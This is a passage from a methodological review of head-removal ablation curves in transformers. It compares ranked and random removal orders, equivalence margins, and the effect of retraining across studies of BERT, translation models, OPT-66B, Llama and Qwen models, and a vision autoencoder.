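The standard model's behaviour is easier to recover with few connections when measured by the area that Elimadi reports, but the robust model's is easier when measured by the number of connections needed for 90% or 95% faithfulness. The last row, calculated from the same measurements, shows that changing the axis alone reverses which model has the larger area. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling in size the same width, so nearly half of it covers circuits with fewer than 128 connections, or 0.4% of the total. Both models' circuits had negative faithfulness at all the sizes measured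 in that range. Half of a linear axis covers circuits with more than 16,000 connections, where both models' circuits are almost perfectly faithful.

Where a curve is flat, a small error in faithfulness can greatly change the number of connections needed to reach a threshold. The standard model's faithfulness was 0.87 with 1,000 connections, 0.89 with 2,000 and 0.90 with 4,000. An increase of 0.03 at 1,000 connections would have cut the number needed to reach 90% from 4,000 to 1,000, the same as for the robust model. The robust model's curve also reached 0.97 with 2,000 connections and then fell to 0.92 with 4,000, so it crossed 95% more than once. The difference between the models at 95% is more convincing than the one at 90%, because the standard model was still at 0.91 with 8,000 connections.

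It therefore makes sense to choose a head-removal curve's axis and main summary measure in advance, and to publish the values at each number of heads removed so that others can calculate a different summary.

### No gap detected, or a gap shown to be small

A $p$-value above 0.05 does not show that the ranked and random curves are the same. With five shuffles, every $p$-value is above 0.05. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, standard tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but they can show that it is too small to matter. The researcher must first choose the smallest difference that would matter.

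*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes setting a margin on each side of zero, based on the smallest effect worth caring about, and running two one-sided tests. One tests whether the gap is below the upper margin, and the other whether it is above the lower one. If both are significant at the 5% level, the gap counts as small by that standard. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must fit entirely between the margins. For removal curves, the interval should come from resampling both the prompts and the random orders, because the average over random orders is also an estimate.

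Suppose the margin is 0.05 in area, and the gap is the random average minus the ranked area:

| Estimated gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 | No gap detected, but a large one is still possible |
| 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.04 | No gap detected, and any gap is small |
| 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.045 | A gap exists, but it is small |
| 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | A gap exists, and it is larger than the margin |

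The estimates in the first two rows are equal and non-significant, but only the second is evidence against a sizeable gap. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the curves, because otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to contain the interval.

Shi and colleagues used a margin differently when they tested whether a circuit performs as well as the full model. Their null hypothesis was that the two are equivalent, meaning that the circuit beats the model on a random prompt with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The test could reject this hypothesis but not confirm it, so a circuit could pass because it matched the model or because there were too few prompts to reveal a difference. They acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses real differences. Lakens's procedure requires evidence that the difference is within the margin, so too little data leads to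 an inconclusive result instead of a pass.

In the additive model, a gap of 0.05 in area corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.1. Ten heads would have that value if five had effects of 0.12 and five had effects of 0.08, which is close to an even spread. But in a large model, an important head can go undetected with the same margin. If one of 144 heads accounts for 10% of the behaviour and the others share the rest equally, that head matters about 16 times as much as any other, yet a perfect ranking gives a gap of only 0.047 in area. The largest gap between the same two curves is 0.093, right after the first removal. A margin on the largest gap is therefore safer than one on the area for a claim that no small group of heads matters much.

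## What the BERT-era pruning studies showed

Researchers ran the first large head-removal experiments between 2019 and 2021, mostly on BERT and on translation models. Most removed the least important heads first, as in pruning, and several retrained the model afterwards. The results are only indirect evidence about localisation, because few of the experiments compared ranked and random orders in a model with fixed weights.

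### Ranked curves without a random order

Michel and colleagues tested a translation model with 288 heads and a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. They removed 10% of the heads at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and did not retrain the models. To remove a head, they set its output to zero. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads, and BERT 40%, with no noticeable drop in performance. After that, performance fell sharply. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads.

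"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" compares the gradient order with the one-at-a-time order in its plots but includes no random order. A good ranking would produce a flat start to these curves even in a model where the choice of heads matters a lot, so the flat start alone doesn't show that it hardly matters which heads are removed.

One of Michel and colleagues' results does suggest that the heads are not all interchangeable. In the translation model, cross-attention heads carry information from the source sentence to the part that generates the translation. When the researchers removed more than 60% of these heads, translation quality dropped drastically. When they removed 80% of either of the other two groups of heads, the model still scored around 30 in BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100), compared with 36 when intact. This narrows the behaviour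 down to a type of head, but not to particular heads within that type.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, later made the missing comparison for BERT. They used models fine-tuned on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and removed heads either at random or in order of the gradient score, without retraining. The average scores were:

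| Heads removed | Lowest gradient score first | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 10% | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| 30% | 84.5 | 79.6 |
| 50% | 79.5 | 69.8 |

The ranking was informative on average, but this was barely visible after the first 10% of removals. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, random removal was slightly ahead of ranked removal at 10% and 30%, then 8.5 points behind at 50%. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, random removal was 1.5 points ahead at 50%. The table gives no spread for the random results, so the small differences could be chance.

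Choi and colleagues also seem to have used raw gradient scores, without Michel and colleagues' normalisation by layer. On CoLA, the scores average 0.03 in BERT's first layer and 0.76 in its last, so removing the lowest-scoring heads first was close to removing whole layers from the bottom up. Testing whether the score also identifies the right heads within each layer would require a layer-matched control.

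In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) removed BERT's heads from most to least important and in reverse, again without retraining or testing a random order. They scored heads by applying a version of integrated gradients to the attention pattern, and removed the same number from every layer, so differences between layers cannot explain their results. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the top two of the 12 heads in each layer, but was nearly 97% when they kept only those two.

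That is higher than fine-tuned BERT normally scores on any of the four tasks used, which suggests that Hao and colleagues chose the heads separately for each example, using its correct answer. If so, part of the gap between the two directions comes from information that could not be used in any fixed ranking. They also ran a fairer test, ranking the heads once on 200 held-out examples. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60% with their ranking and 40% with the gradient score, compared with about 33% for guessing.

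### A straight line early in training

Michel and colleagues came closest to a curve without separation early in a model's training. They trained a smaller German-to-English translation model and repeated the removal experiment after each epoch (one pass through the training data). After epochs 1 and 2, performance fell linearly as they removed heads, which they took to mean that most heads were about equally important. From epoch 10 onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score.

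But in the additive model described earlier, a useless ranking also gives a straight line on average, even if some heads matter more than others. The gradient score may have contained little information about a model at that stage.

The spread of the random curves could help distinguish the two explanations, because the curves would coincide if the heads mattered equally and scatter if a few mattered much more than the rest.

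### Good, random and bad subnetworks

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, compared selected parts of BERT with random parts. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one (a "winning ticket") that could match its performance if trained alone. Prasanna et al. removed MLPs as well as heads, and compared subnetworks of a single size for each task instead of plotting an ablation curve.

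Prasanna et al. (2020) fine-tuned BERT on a task and gave every head and MLP a gradient-based score. At each step they removed the lowest-scoring MLP and 10% of the heads, stopping before performance fell below 90% of the full model's. They then removed more heads alone, and more MLPs alone, under the same limit. They called the remaining heads and MLPs, usually more than half of the model, the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, they drew a random subnetwork of the same size from the whole model. They also built a "bad" subnetwork from everything they had pruned, adding randomly chosen parts of the "good" one to match its size.

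They did all this with five random seeds and tested every subnetwork twice. The first test used the subnetwork as it was. For the second, they reset its weights to their values before fine-tuning and trained it on the task again. The average results for six of the nine tasks were:

| Task | Full model | Good, before | Random, before | Bad, before | Good, after | Random, after | Bad, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
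| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

"Before" and "after" mean before and after retraining. The figures are accuracies, except for STS-B (judging how similar two sentences are) and CoLA, where they are correlations. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and RTE is a small dataset with a task similar to MNLI's.

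Before retraining, the good subnetworks beat the random ones on all six tasks, by 0.14 on average. After retraining, the average gap was 0.02, and the random subnetworks were ahead on two tasks. The paper is known for this near-tie, but later descriptions often omit that it appears mainly after retraining. Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021), in *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, write that "all tickets perform equally well" when about half of BERT's weights remain. This is too strong even after retraining, when the bad subnetworks were still 0.12 behind the good ones on QNLI and 0.14 behind on STS-B.

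The gap before retraining is weaker evidence than it looks. The stopping rule determines the scores of the good subnetworks (on MNLI, 90% of 0.84 is 0.76), so only the scores of the random and bad subnetworks are informative. Prasanna and colleagues also chose the good subnetworks on the same examples they used for testing, and warned that they did not expect them to generalise to other data.

The random subnetworks also varied widely. On MNLI, their scores before retraining had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the five seeds, more than the 0.12 gap between the good and random averages, so some random subnetworks may have done as well as the good ones. The results for any single task are therefore weak evidence, but the agreement across all six tasks is more convincing.

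Subnetworks this large must also overlap. If pruning keeps 70 good parts out of 100, a random set of 70 contains 49 of them on average. The bad set consists of the 30 removed parts and 40 of the good ones, so it still has more than half of what the pruning selected. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a random sample contains enough good heads and MLPs to match the performance of the good subnetwork.

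The pruning also kept different heads with each seed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.15 and 0.32 across the five seeds, depending on the task. Prasanna and colleagues explain that most heads had low scores at any step, so the pruning could have chosen among many of them with about equal success. Each seed also produced a separately fine-tuned model, and the same task could have ended up depending on different heads in each, so the low agreement does not show that each model lacked important heads.

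### Smaller subnetworks and a range of sizes

Prasanna and colleagues reduced the overlap in a second experiment by keeping only the heads and MLPs that had survived pruning with all five seeds, which left 10–30% of the model. The bad subnetworks now consisted of the heads and MLPs least likely to survive, and the random ones came from those in neither group.

| Task | Good, before | Random, before | Bad, before | Good, after | Random, after | Bad, after |
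|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| QNLI | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| STS-B | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CoLA | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Before retraining, nearly every subnetwork scored close to chance. On MNLI and SST-2, the scores were too low for one choice of parts to do worse than another, so the lack of a gap there can't be used to judge the ranking. After retraining, the three kinds of subnetwork scored about the same on MNLI and SST-2, but the good ones scored far higher than the others on STS-B and CoLA.

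The amount of training data may be part of the reason. A badly chosen subnetwork has less to learn from on CoLA and STS-B, which have 10,000 training examples or fewer, than on MNLI, which has 393,000, or SST-2, which has 67,000. Dataset size cannot be the whole reason, because the good subnetworks also did best on QNLI, which has 108,000 examples.

Liang and colleagues tested more points on the curve. They used the same gradient score to make selected, random and reversed subnetworks of BERT at eight sizes, starting with 10% of heads and 10% of MLPs removed, and retrained all of them. With light pruning, the selected subnetworks beat the random ones and even the full model. Choosing the best size for each task raised the average GLUE score by 0.9 points with 87% of the weights left. As the pruning became heavier, the selected subnetworks' advantage over the random ones shrank until it disappeared.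 Testing at only one size could therefore have shown either a clear gap or none.

The reversed subnetworks, which kept the lowest-scoring parts, did much worse even with light pruning. This seems to conflict with the strong results of Prasanna and colleagues' bad subnetworks. One likely explanation is that Prasanna and colleagues filled up their bad subnetworks with parts picked at random from those that survived pruning, which probably included some of the highest-scoring heads, whereas Liang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads first.

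### Random heads and specialised heads

Budhraja and colleagues found that BERT could lose a random half of its heads and recover with retraining. They ran similar tests on a translation model with 144 heads, removing heads at random and then training for another 30 epochs. Removing 60% of the heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15, from unpruned scores of 29.09 for English to Russian and 27.95 for English to German. Removing 25% raised it slightly. Even with one head left in each layer of each attention type, BLEU fell by only 1.62 for Russian and 1.03 for German.

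They then tested whether keeping heads that earlier work had called important helped. At each of five pruning levels, one model kept most of the supposedly important heads and another removed them. After retraining, the two never differed by more than 0.40 BLEU. Keeping the important heads was better at three levels and worse at two. Random choices of heads gave a standard deviation of about 0.2 BLEU, so differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance.

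However, this experiment tested a rule about layers rather than a ranking of heads. Budhraja and colleagues counted a head as important if it was in the lower layers of encoder or decoder self-attention, or the higher layers of cross-attention. Within each layer, they chose heads at random, so a good score for individual heads might still have helped.

The rule came from Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), who drew almost the opposite conclusion about which heads matter in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They studied the 48 encoder heads of a translation model and found three kinds of specialised head. Some attend to a neighbouring word, some link words by grammar (such as a verb and its object), and one in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

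Voita and colleagues tested which heads a model could do without by giving each one a gate that could close during further training and adding a penalty for every open gate. The specialised heads were removed last. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the English-to-Russian translation score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

They did not compare this with random removal, but Budhraja and colleagues' results come close to supplying the control. Both groups trained translation models of the same size on 2.5 million English–Russian sentence pairs, and Budhraja and colleagues copied the numbers of heads that Voita and colleagues had kept in the encoder and decoder. Voita and colleagues also trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned ones. The table gives the change in BLEU from each group's full model:

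| Heads kept (of 144) | Chosen by learned gates | Trained from scratch | Chosen at random, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.85 |

The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models separately, their full models scored 29.6 and 29.09, and the split between the decoder's two types of attention is not quite the same. Still, the pattern suggests that the choice of heads matters more as fewer remain, even after retraining. With about half of the heads left, random selection lowered the score by almost nothing, which fits Budhraja and colleagues' conclusion. With 26 left, it lowered the score more than twice as much as selection by learned gates did.

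The same table is also evidence against a strong reading of Voita and colleagues' result. A new model with 26 heads scored within 1.2 BLEU of the full model without inheriting any specialised heads. Any well-trained model with that many heads in those layers could therefore achieve most of the translation quality.

### Removing single weights

Retraining does not always bring the performance of random subnetworks close to that of selected ones. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) removed individual weights from BERT instead of whole heads. They fine-tuned the model, removed the 10% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their pretrained values, and repeated this until the network reached the target size. They then trained this subnetwork on the task and compared it with one whose weights they had removed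 at random.

| Task | Weights removed | Full model | Selected, retrained | Random, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 |
| STS-B | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |

On the three tasks for which Chen and colleagues plotted every size, random removal came close to their method only when they removed 10–20% of the weights, if at all. Prasanna and colleagues found the same contrast between removing single weights and removing whole heads and MLPs. When they removed single weights, the retrained good subnetworks scored 0.84 on MNLI, the random ones 0.76 and the bad ones 0.62, but all three scored within 0.01 of each other when they removed whole heads and MLPs.

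A plausible reason is that removing random weights damages every head and every MLP at once, while removing a random half of the heads leaves the other half intact for retraining to build on. Results from pruning weights are therefore a poor guide to head-removal curves, although they do show that retraining does not always produce a near-tie.

### What retraining changes

The effect of retraining can be much larger than the effect of choosing heads well. Choi and colleagues and Budhraja and colleagues both removed half of the heads from the same size of BERT, and four of their tasks overlap (MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2). The average accuracies on those four were:

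| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 90 |
| Random half removed, no retraining | 70 |
| Lowest-scoring half removed, no retraining | 84 |
| Random half removed, then 10 epochs of retraining | 89 |

The first figure is nearly the same in both studies. Using gradient scores to choose which heads to remove recovered 14 of the 20 points lost with random removal. Retraining recovered 19 without any ranking, which left at most about one point for a better ranking to gain at this size.

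Let $\theta$ be the weights of the trained model. A removal curve without retraining plots

$$P(S; \theta),$$

the performance of one fixed model after the removal of a set of heads $S$. With retraining, the curve becomes

$$P(S; \theta_S),$$

where $\theta_S$ stands for the weights that training finds once $S$ is gone. Each set of heads now has its own weights, so every point on the curve belongs to a different model. In the Mary task, suppose one head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence. If researchers remove it and retrain, another head may learn to copy names, and performance returns. The original model depended on the first head all the same.

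The studies show signs of this kind of takeover. As Voita and colleagues closed more gates, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammar. They had frozen the decoder's weights in this experiment so that the encoder heads' functions could not move into the decoder. Budhraja and colleagues found that, after retraining, BERT's remaining heads had all changed by similar amounts, with no particular group making up for the missing ones.

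Prasanna and colleagues also gave BERT random weights, removed heads and MLPs at random, and trained what was left. It scored 0.78 on SST-2 and 0.63 on MNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 0.51 and 0.35. Before that training, the network could not judge film reviews, so it contained no such ability to locate. The "bad" subnetworks with pretrained weights scored 0.85 and 0.80, so pretraining helped, but a good part of a retrained score can come from the retraining itself.

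If other heads perform almost as well as the selected heads after retraining, they can learn the task too. If the selected heads perform better, they are a better starting point for learning it. Either result is useful to someone who wants a smaller model, but neither shows which heads the original model was using. Testing that requires removing heads while keeping the weights fixed.

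## Ranked and random removal in recent models

More recent studies tend to remove heads from large language models without retraining the models. The studies differ in whether they include random removal orders and in how closely those orders match the ranked one.

### Spare capacity in OPT-66B

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) removed heads from OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly questions about science, common sense or a short text, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. For each task, they ranked the heads by a gradient score similar to that of Michel and colleagues and removed them 10% at a time, lowest scores first.

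Average accuracy changed little until Bansal and colleagues had removed about 70% of the heads. With one ranking for all the tasks and five examples in the prompt, it fell from 59% to 57% at 60% removal and to 53% at 70%.

Neither the main text nor the appendix includes a random removal order, so the result is better evidence that OPT-66B has spare capacity than that the ranking is good.

In the nearest thing to a control, Bansal and colleagues pruned the model for one task using another task's ranking. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on three tasks hardly changed until half the heads were removed, whichever ranking they used. At 70% removal the ranking mattered, and accuracy on two commonsense tasks, COPA and Winogrande, fell sharply when the ranking came from ReCoRD, a reading task. With five examples in the prompt, this difference faded away.

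Another task's ranking is far from random, though. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD had a 71% overlap with the top 30% for COPA and a 76% overlap with the top 30% for Winogrande, while two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 30%. All of these orders therefore kept many of the same heads until late in the removal, and a shuffled order might have done much more damage.

### Five rankings in 17 models

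Pinier and colleagues compared ranked and random removal much more thoroughly. They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B from the earlier example. The set also includes other Llama models and Qwen2.5 models, with and without instruction tuning, as well as Microsoft's Phi-4 and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama.

Each prompt shows three solved sequences that follow one of eight patterns, then the first seven items of a new sequence with the same pattern. For AAABAAA, the seven items might be "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and the correct answer from the four options is "risk". An answer counts as correct only if the right word is the most likely next token in the whole vocabulary, so a model that no longer picks one of the options can score below 25%. On 200 of these prompts, the intact models scored between 25.0% and 87.5%.

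Pinier and colleagues ranked all the heads in each model in five ways:

| Ranking | What puts a head near the top |
|---|---|
| Patching | Inserting its normal output into a prompt with a scrambled pattern makes the right answer more likely |
| Concept | Its outputs are alike for prompts with the same pattern, even when the words or the answer format differ |
| Brain | Its outputs differ between patterns in much the same way as people's EEG recordings do |
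| Repetition | It attends to repeated items, such as the As in AAABAAA |
| Novelty | It attends to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA |

Only the patching ranking estimates how a head affects the answer. The other four rankings describe a head's outputs or its attention, and the removal curves test whether those properties are related to performance.

For most of the models, Pinier and colleagues estimated the patching scores by attribution patching, and they checked these estimates against full activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150, but the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60. The top of the ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the rest, which suits a curve that removes the most important heads first.

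Pinier and colleagues derived the repetition and novelty rankings from the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B. They grouped these heads by which items they attended to in each pattern, then averaged the attention within two of the groups to get a repetition template and a novelty template. They ranked every head in every model by its correlation with each template.

They removed heads from the highest score down by setting their outputs to zero at every position. They measured accuracy after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32, 50, 80, 125 and 200 removals, then at wider intervals until no heads were left. For the control, they shuffled all the heads five times and removed every head in each shuffled order. At each point, they had removed as many heads in the random orders as in the ranked one, but not from the same layers.

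With five random orders, the rank test cannot give a $p$-value below 0.17 for any one model, so most of the evidence has to come from agreement between models.

### How far the curves separated

The table shows the average over all 17 models. The extra loss is the random orders' average accuracy minus the ranked order's:

| Ranking | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Heads removed at that point |
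|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty | 0.3 at most | – |

The patching order and the concept order both did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. The average gap of 42.6 points understates the gap in the stronger models, because it includes weaker models, and a model that starts at 25% cannot lose more than 25 points.

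In Llama-3.1-70B, removing heads in the patching order took accuracy below 25% within 125 heads and to zero after 800, or 15.6% of the total. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%. At zero, the model must have been either systematically picking wrong options or no longer giving any of the options, so some of the loss may have little to do with the pattern. Pinier and colleagues also recorded which of the four options each model rated highest, and plotting accuracy from those ratings would help to distinguish these two explanations.

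The gap between ranked and random removal can also be large when very few heads are removed. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on school maths problems by 40.6%, while removing five random heads cut it by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8. On plain arithmetic, removing the selected heads cut performance by 60.2%, and removing random heads made no clear difference. Removing the selected heads lowered performance on general tasks by only 1.0%, so it had not damaged the model generally.

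### A near-tie that did not hold across models

The brain order did more damage than random removal in 15 of 17 models, again averaged over the first 30% of heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, it stayed close to the random orders, and from that model alone it would have been reasonable to conclude that the brain score is unrelated to which heads matter.

If each model's result were a fair coin toss, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would happen about once in 850 tries. The real odds are less extreme because the models are related. Seven are Llama models, eight are Qwen models, and the DeepSeek model derives from a Llama one. Models with the same number of heads may also have been tested with the same five random orders, since Pinier and colleagues generated the orders from one seed.

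A gap of this size is easy to miss in a single model. With 200 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and five shuffles give only a rough estimate of the average for random removal. Alternatively, the brain score may be uninformative in Llama-3.1-70B but informative in most of the other models. Testing that model with more shuffles and prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

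Either way, the near-tie reflected the choice of ranking, since the patching order separated strongly in the same model on the same task.

The brain and patching scores were almost uncorrelated. Across all heads, their rank correlation was 0.03 in Llama-3.1-70B and averaged 0.02 over the 17 models. The brain score may still have beaten random removal because most heads have tiny patching effects and are ranked almost arbitrarily, which would hide a relationship among the few that matter. The brain score may also favour layers where removing any head does more damage.

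### Less damage than random removal

Removing novelty heads first did less damage than random removal over most of the curve. With 30% of the heads removed, accuracy averaged 14 points higher across models than with the random orders. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% after 800 removals, while accuracy under the median random order fell below 50%.

One explanation is that the novelty ranking is close to the reverse of the repetition ranking. The correlation between the two scores was −0.83, so removing novelty heads first tends to leave repetition heads until last. Since removing repetition heads first does more damage than random removal, the opposite order should do less. The repetition and novelty curves may therefore show largely the same finding.

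The layers may also explain part of the result. This is an inference, because Pinier and colleagues did not plot layer-matched random orders, but another of their experiments on Llama-3.1-70B points the same way. They took the 130 most repetition-like heads, which were in layers 16 to 35 of the model's 80, and compared them with novelty heads from the same or nearby layers. They also drew random heads that fitted neither template, in the same proportions by layer. The last row of the table comes from the main removal curve:

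| Heads removed | Number | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most repetition-like | 130 | 5.5 |
| Novelty heads from similar layers | 130 | 15 |
| Random heads from similar layers (average of five sets) | 25 | 3.8 |
| Most novelty-like, from any layer | 800 | 8 |

Removing the 130 novelty heads in these layers lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as removing the 800 top-ranked novelty heads. It also did more damage than removing the repetition heads, the reverse of the main curves. A plausible reason is that the top-ranked novelty heads are mostly in layers where removing heads does little damage. The random orders draw from every layer, so they would remove more of the heads that matter.

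The comparison is rough. Of the 130 novelty heads, 103 came from a nearby layer, up to five layers away, because the right layer had too few. The heads only had to pass a novelty threshold, so they were not necessarily the most novelty-like in those layers. Pinier and colleagues also did not include a random set of 130 heads from the same layers. They used 25 random heads because they were trying to match the damage from removing the repetition heads, rather than the number of heads.

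Pinier and colleagues also tried the novelty order on eight tasks in Llama-3.1-70B, including finding a fact in a long text and working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing heads in this order did less damage than the median random order on seven of the tasks, and the damage on ordinary prose was within the range of the random orders. This could be because the novelty heads are in layers that matter little for any task, or because the heads themselves are unimportant whatever layer they are in. Layer-matched controls, which Pinier and colleagues recommend for future work, would distinguish the two explanations.

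Matching random sets to the ranked heads by layer can change the random baseline a lot. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed groups of heads and measured how much of a model's advantage on repeated text disappeared. In GPT-Neo, a language model similar to GPT-2, random sets of the same size removed 63.5% of the advantage, while layer-matched random sets removed 97.1%. A set of heads that removed the entire advantage would have beaten the layer-matched sets by only 2.9 percentage points. In GPT-2-large the two controls were much closer, at 20.3% and 23.9%.

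### Rankings that favour the middle layers

Two studies of reasoning ranked heads by how they share information with other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of each head's output at every step while a model wrote 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated synergy, which is information available only from both heads together, and redundancy, which is information that either head provides by itself. Heads with high synergy and low redundancy ranked highest.

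In three models, the top-ranked heads were removed first. In a fourth, DeepSeek V2 Lite, experts were removed instead, which are alternative MLP blocks that the model switches between. In all four models, removal in ranked order changed the output more, as measured by KL divergence, than the average of five random orders.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested accuracy on competition maths problems. They added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads instead of removing them. Accuracy fell most when they chose the most synergistic heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they chose the most redundant heads.

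Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used a similar score and plotted accuracy for all three removal orders. They ranked the heads in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using the models' answers to ten school maths problems. They then removed heads from the highest score down, from the lowest score up, and at random, leaving the first and last layers intact. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy on problems of the same kind fell fastest when they removed the highest-scoring heads first and slowest when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first, with random removal in between.

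Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in the other four models, but in their appendix they say only that highest-first removal was "typically" more damaging than random removal. They plot the results without a significance test. They also repeated the random order with several seeds only "when available", so some of the random curves may come from a single shuffle. The agreement across models is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how large or reliable the gap is in any one model.

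Zhang and colleagues also describe removing a head inconsistently. In the text, they zero the head's slices of the query and output matrices, but their formulas zero two slices of the output matrix. Taken literally, the formulas would also delete part of every other head's contribution, like the faulty code that Huang found. This is probably a misprint, but it is worth checking in the code.

In both studies, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers and the lowest-scoring were nearer the input and output. Without a layer-matched control, the curves may show only that the middle layers matter more. That would still support Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion that abstract reasoning develops in the middle layers.

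### Twenty random orders in a vision model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, removed heads in 20 random orders to test a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Its encoder processes the visible parts and its decoder produces the missing ones. The researchers removed only the decoder's 128 heads, so the curves cannot show how much the task depends on heads in the encoder.

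The task used Kanizsa squares, in which four discs with pieces cut out create the impression of a square between them. Li and colleagues made 16 versions with curved sides, hid the gaps between the discs, and measured how well the model drew the missing edges. They scored the heads by removing them one at a time, and ranked them separately on three measures of edge quality. Removing the top-ranked heads first generally did more damage than removing heads in random orders.

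Twenty random orders are just enough for a $p$-value below 0.05, but the rank test would not be valid here because Li and colleagues used the same 16 images to rank the heads and to draw the curves. They therefore limit their conclusion to those images.

They avoided this problem in another experiment, where the model had to fill in a hidden piece of a line. They ranked the heads on 24 images and tested the removals on 40 others. The average error, multiplied by 1,000, was 56.0 with all the heads in place, 60.4 after one removal, 70.2 after four and 80.7 after 32. Removing the first four heads therefore caused more than half of the increase. The intact model's error was 81.7 when the visible pieces of the line were out of alignment.

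This experiment had no random order, however, so some of the increase may have come simply from removing a quarter of the decoder's heads.

Which heads mattered also depended on the task. When Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the 16 most important for completing lines included none of the 16 most important for placing the curved edges accurately. Two random sets of 16 from the 128 heads would share two on average, so the overlap was no greater than chance. A ranking from one of these tasks might therefore do no better than a random order on the other, even though both involve filling in a missing outline.

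## What it means when the curves do not separate

If a most-important-first curve stays inside the band of random curves from the first removal to the last, then removing heads in that order does no clearly greater damage than removing them at random, under this ablation method and metric. This ranking therefore does not localise the behaviour in heads. Concluding that the behaviour is not localised would be a much stronger claim, because it would cover every possible ranking.

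Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked heads, $P(S)$ the performance after removing a set $S$, and $\bar{R}(k)$ the average random curve. The weak reading of the plot is

$$P(T_k) \approx \bar{R}(k) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

and the strong reading is

$$\min_{|S|=k} P(S) \approx \bar{R}(k) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where "≈" means within a margin chosen in advance. The strong reading implies the weak one, but a single ranked curve in GPT-2 small covers at most 143 of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads that the strong reading is about. Both readings concern a model with fixed weights, so a near-tie after retraining supports neither.

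### The case for the strong reading

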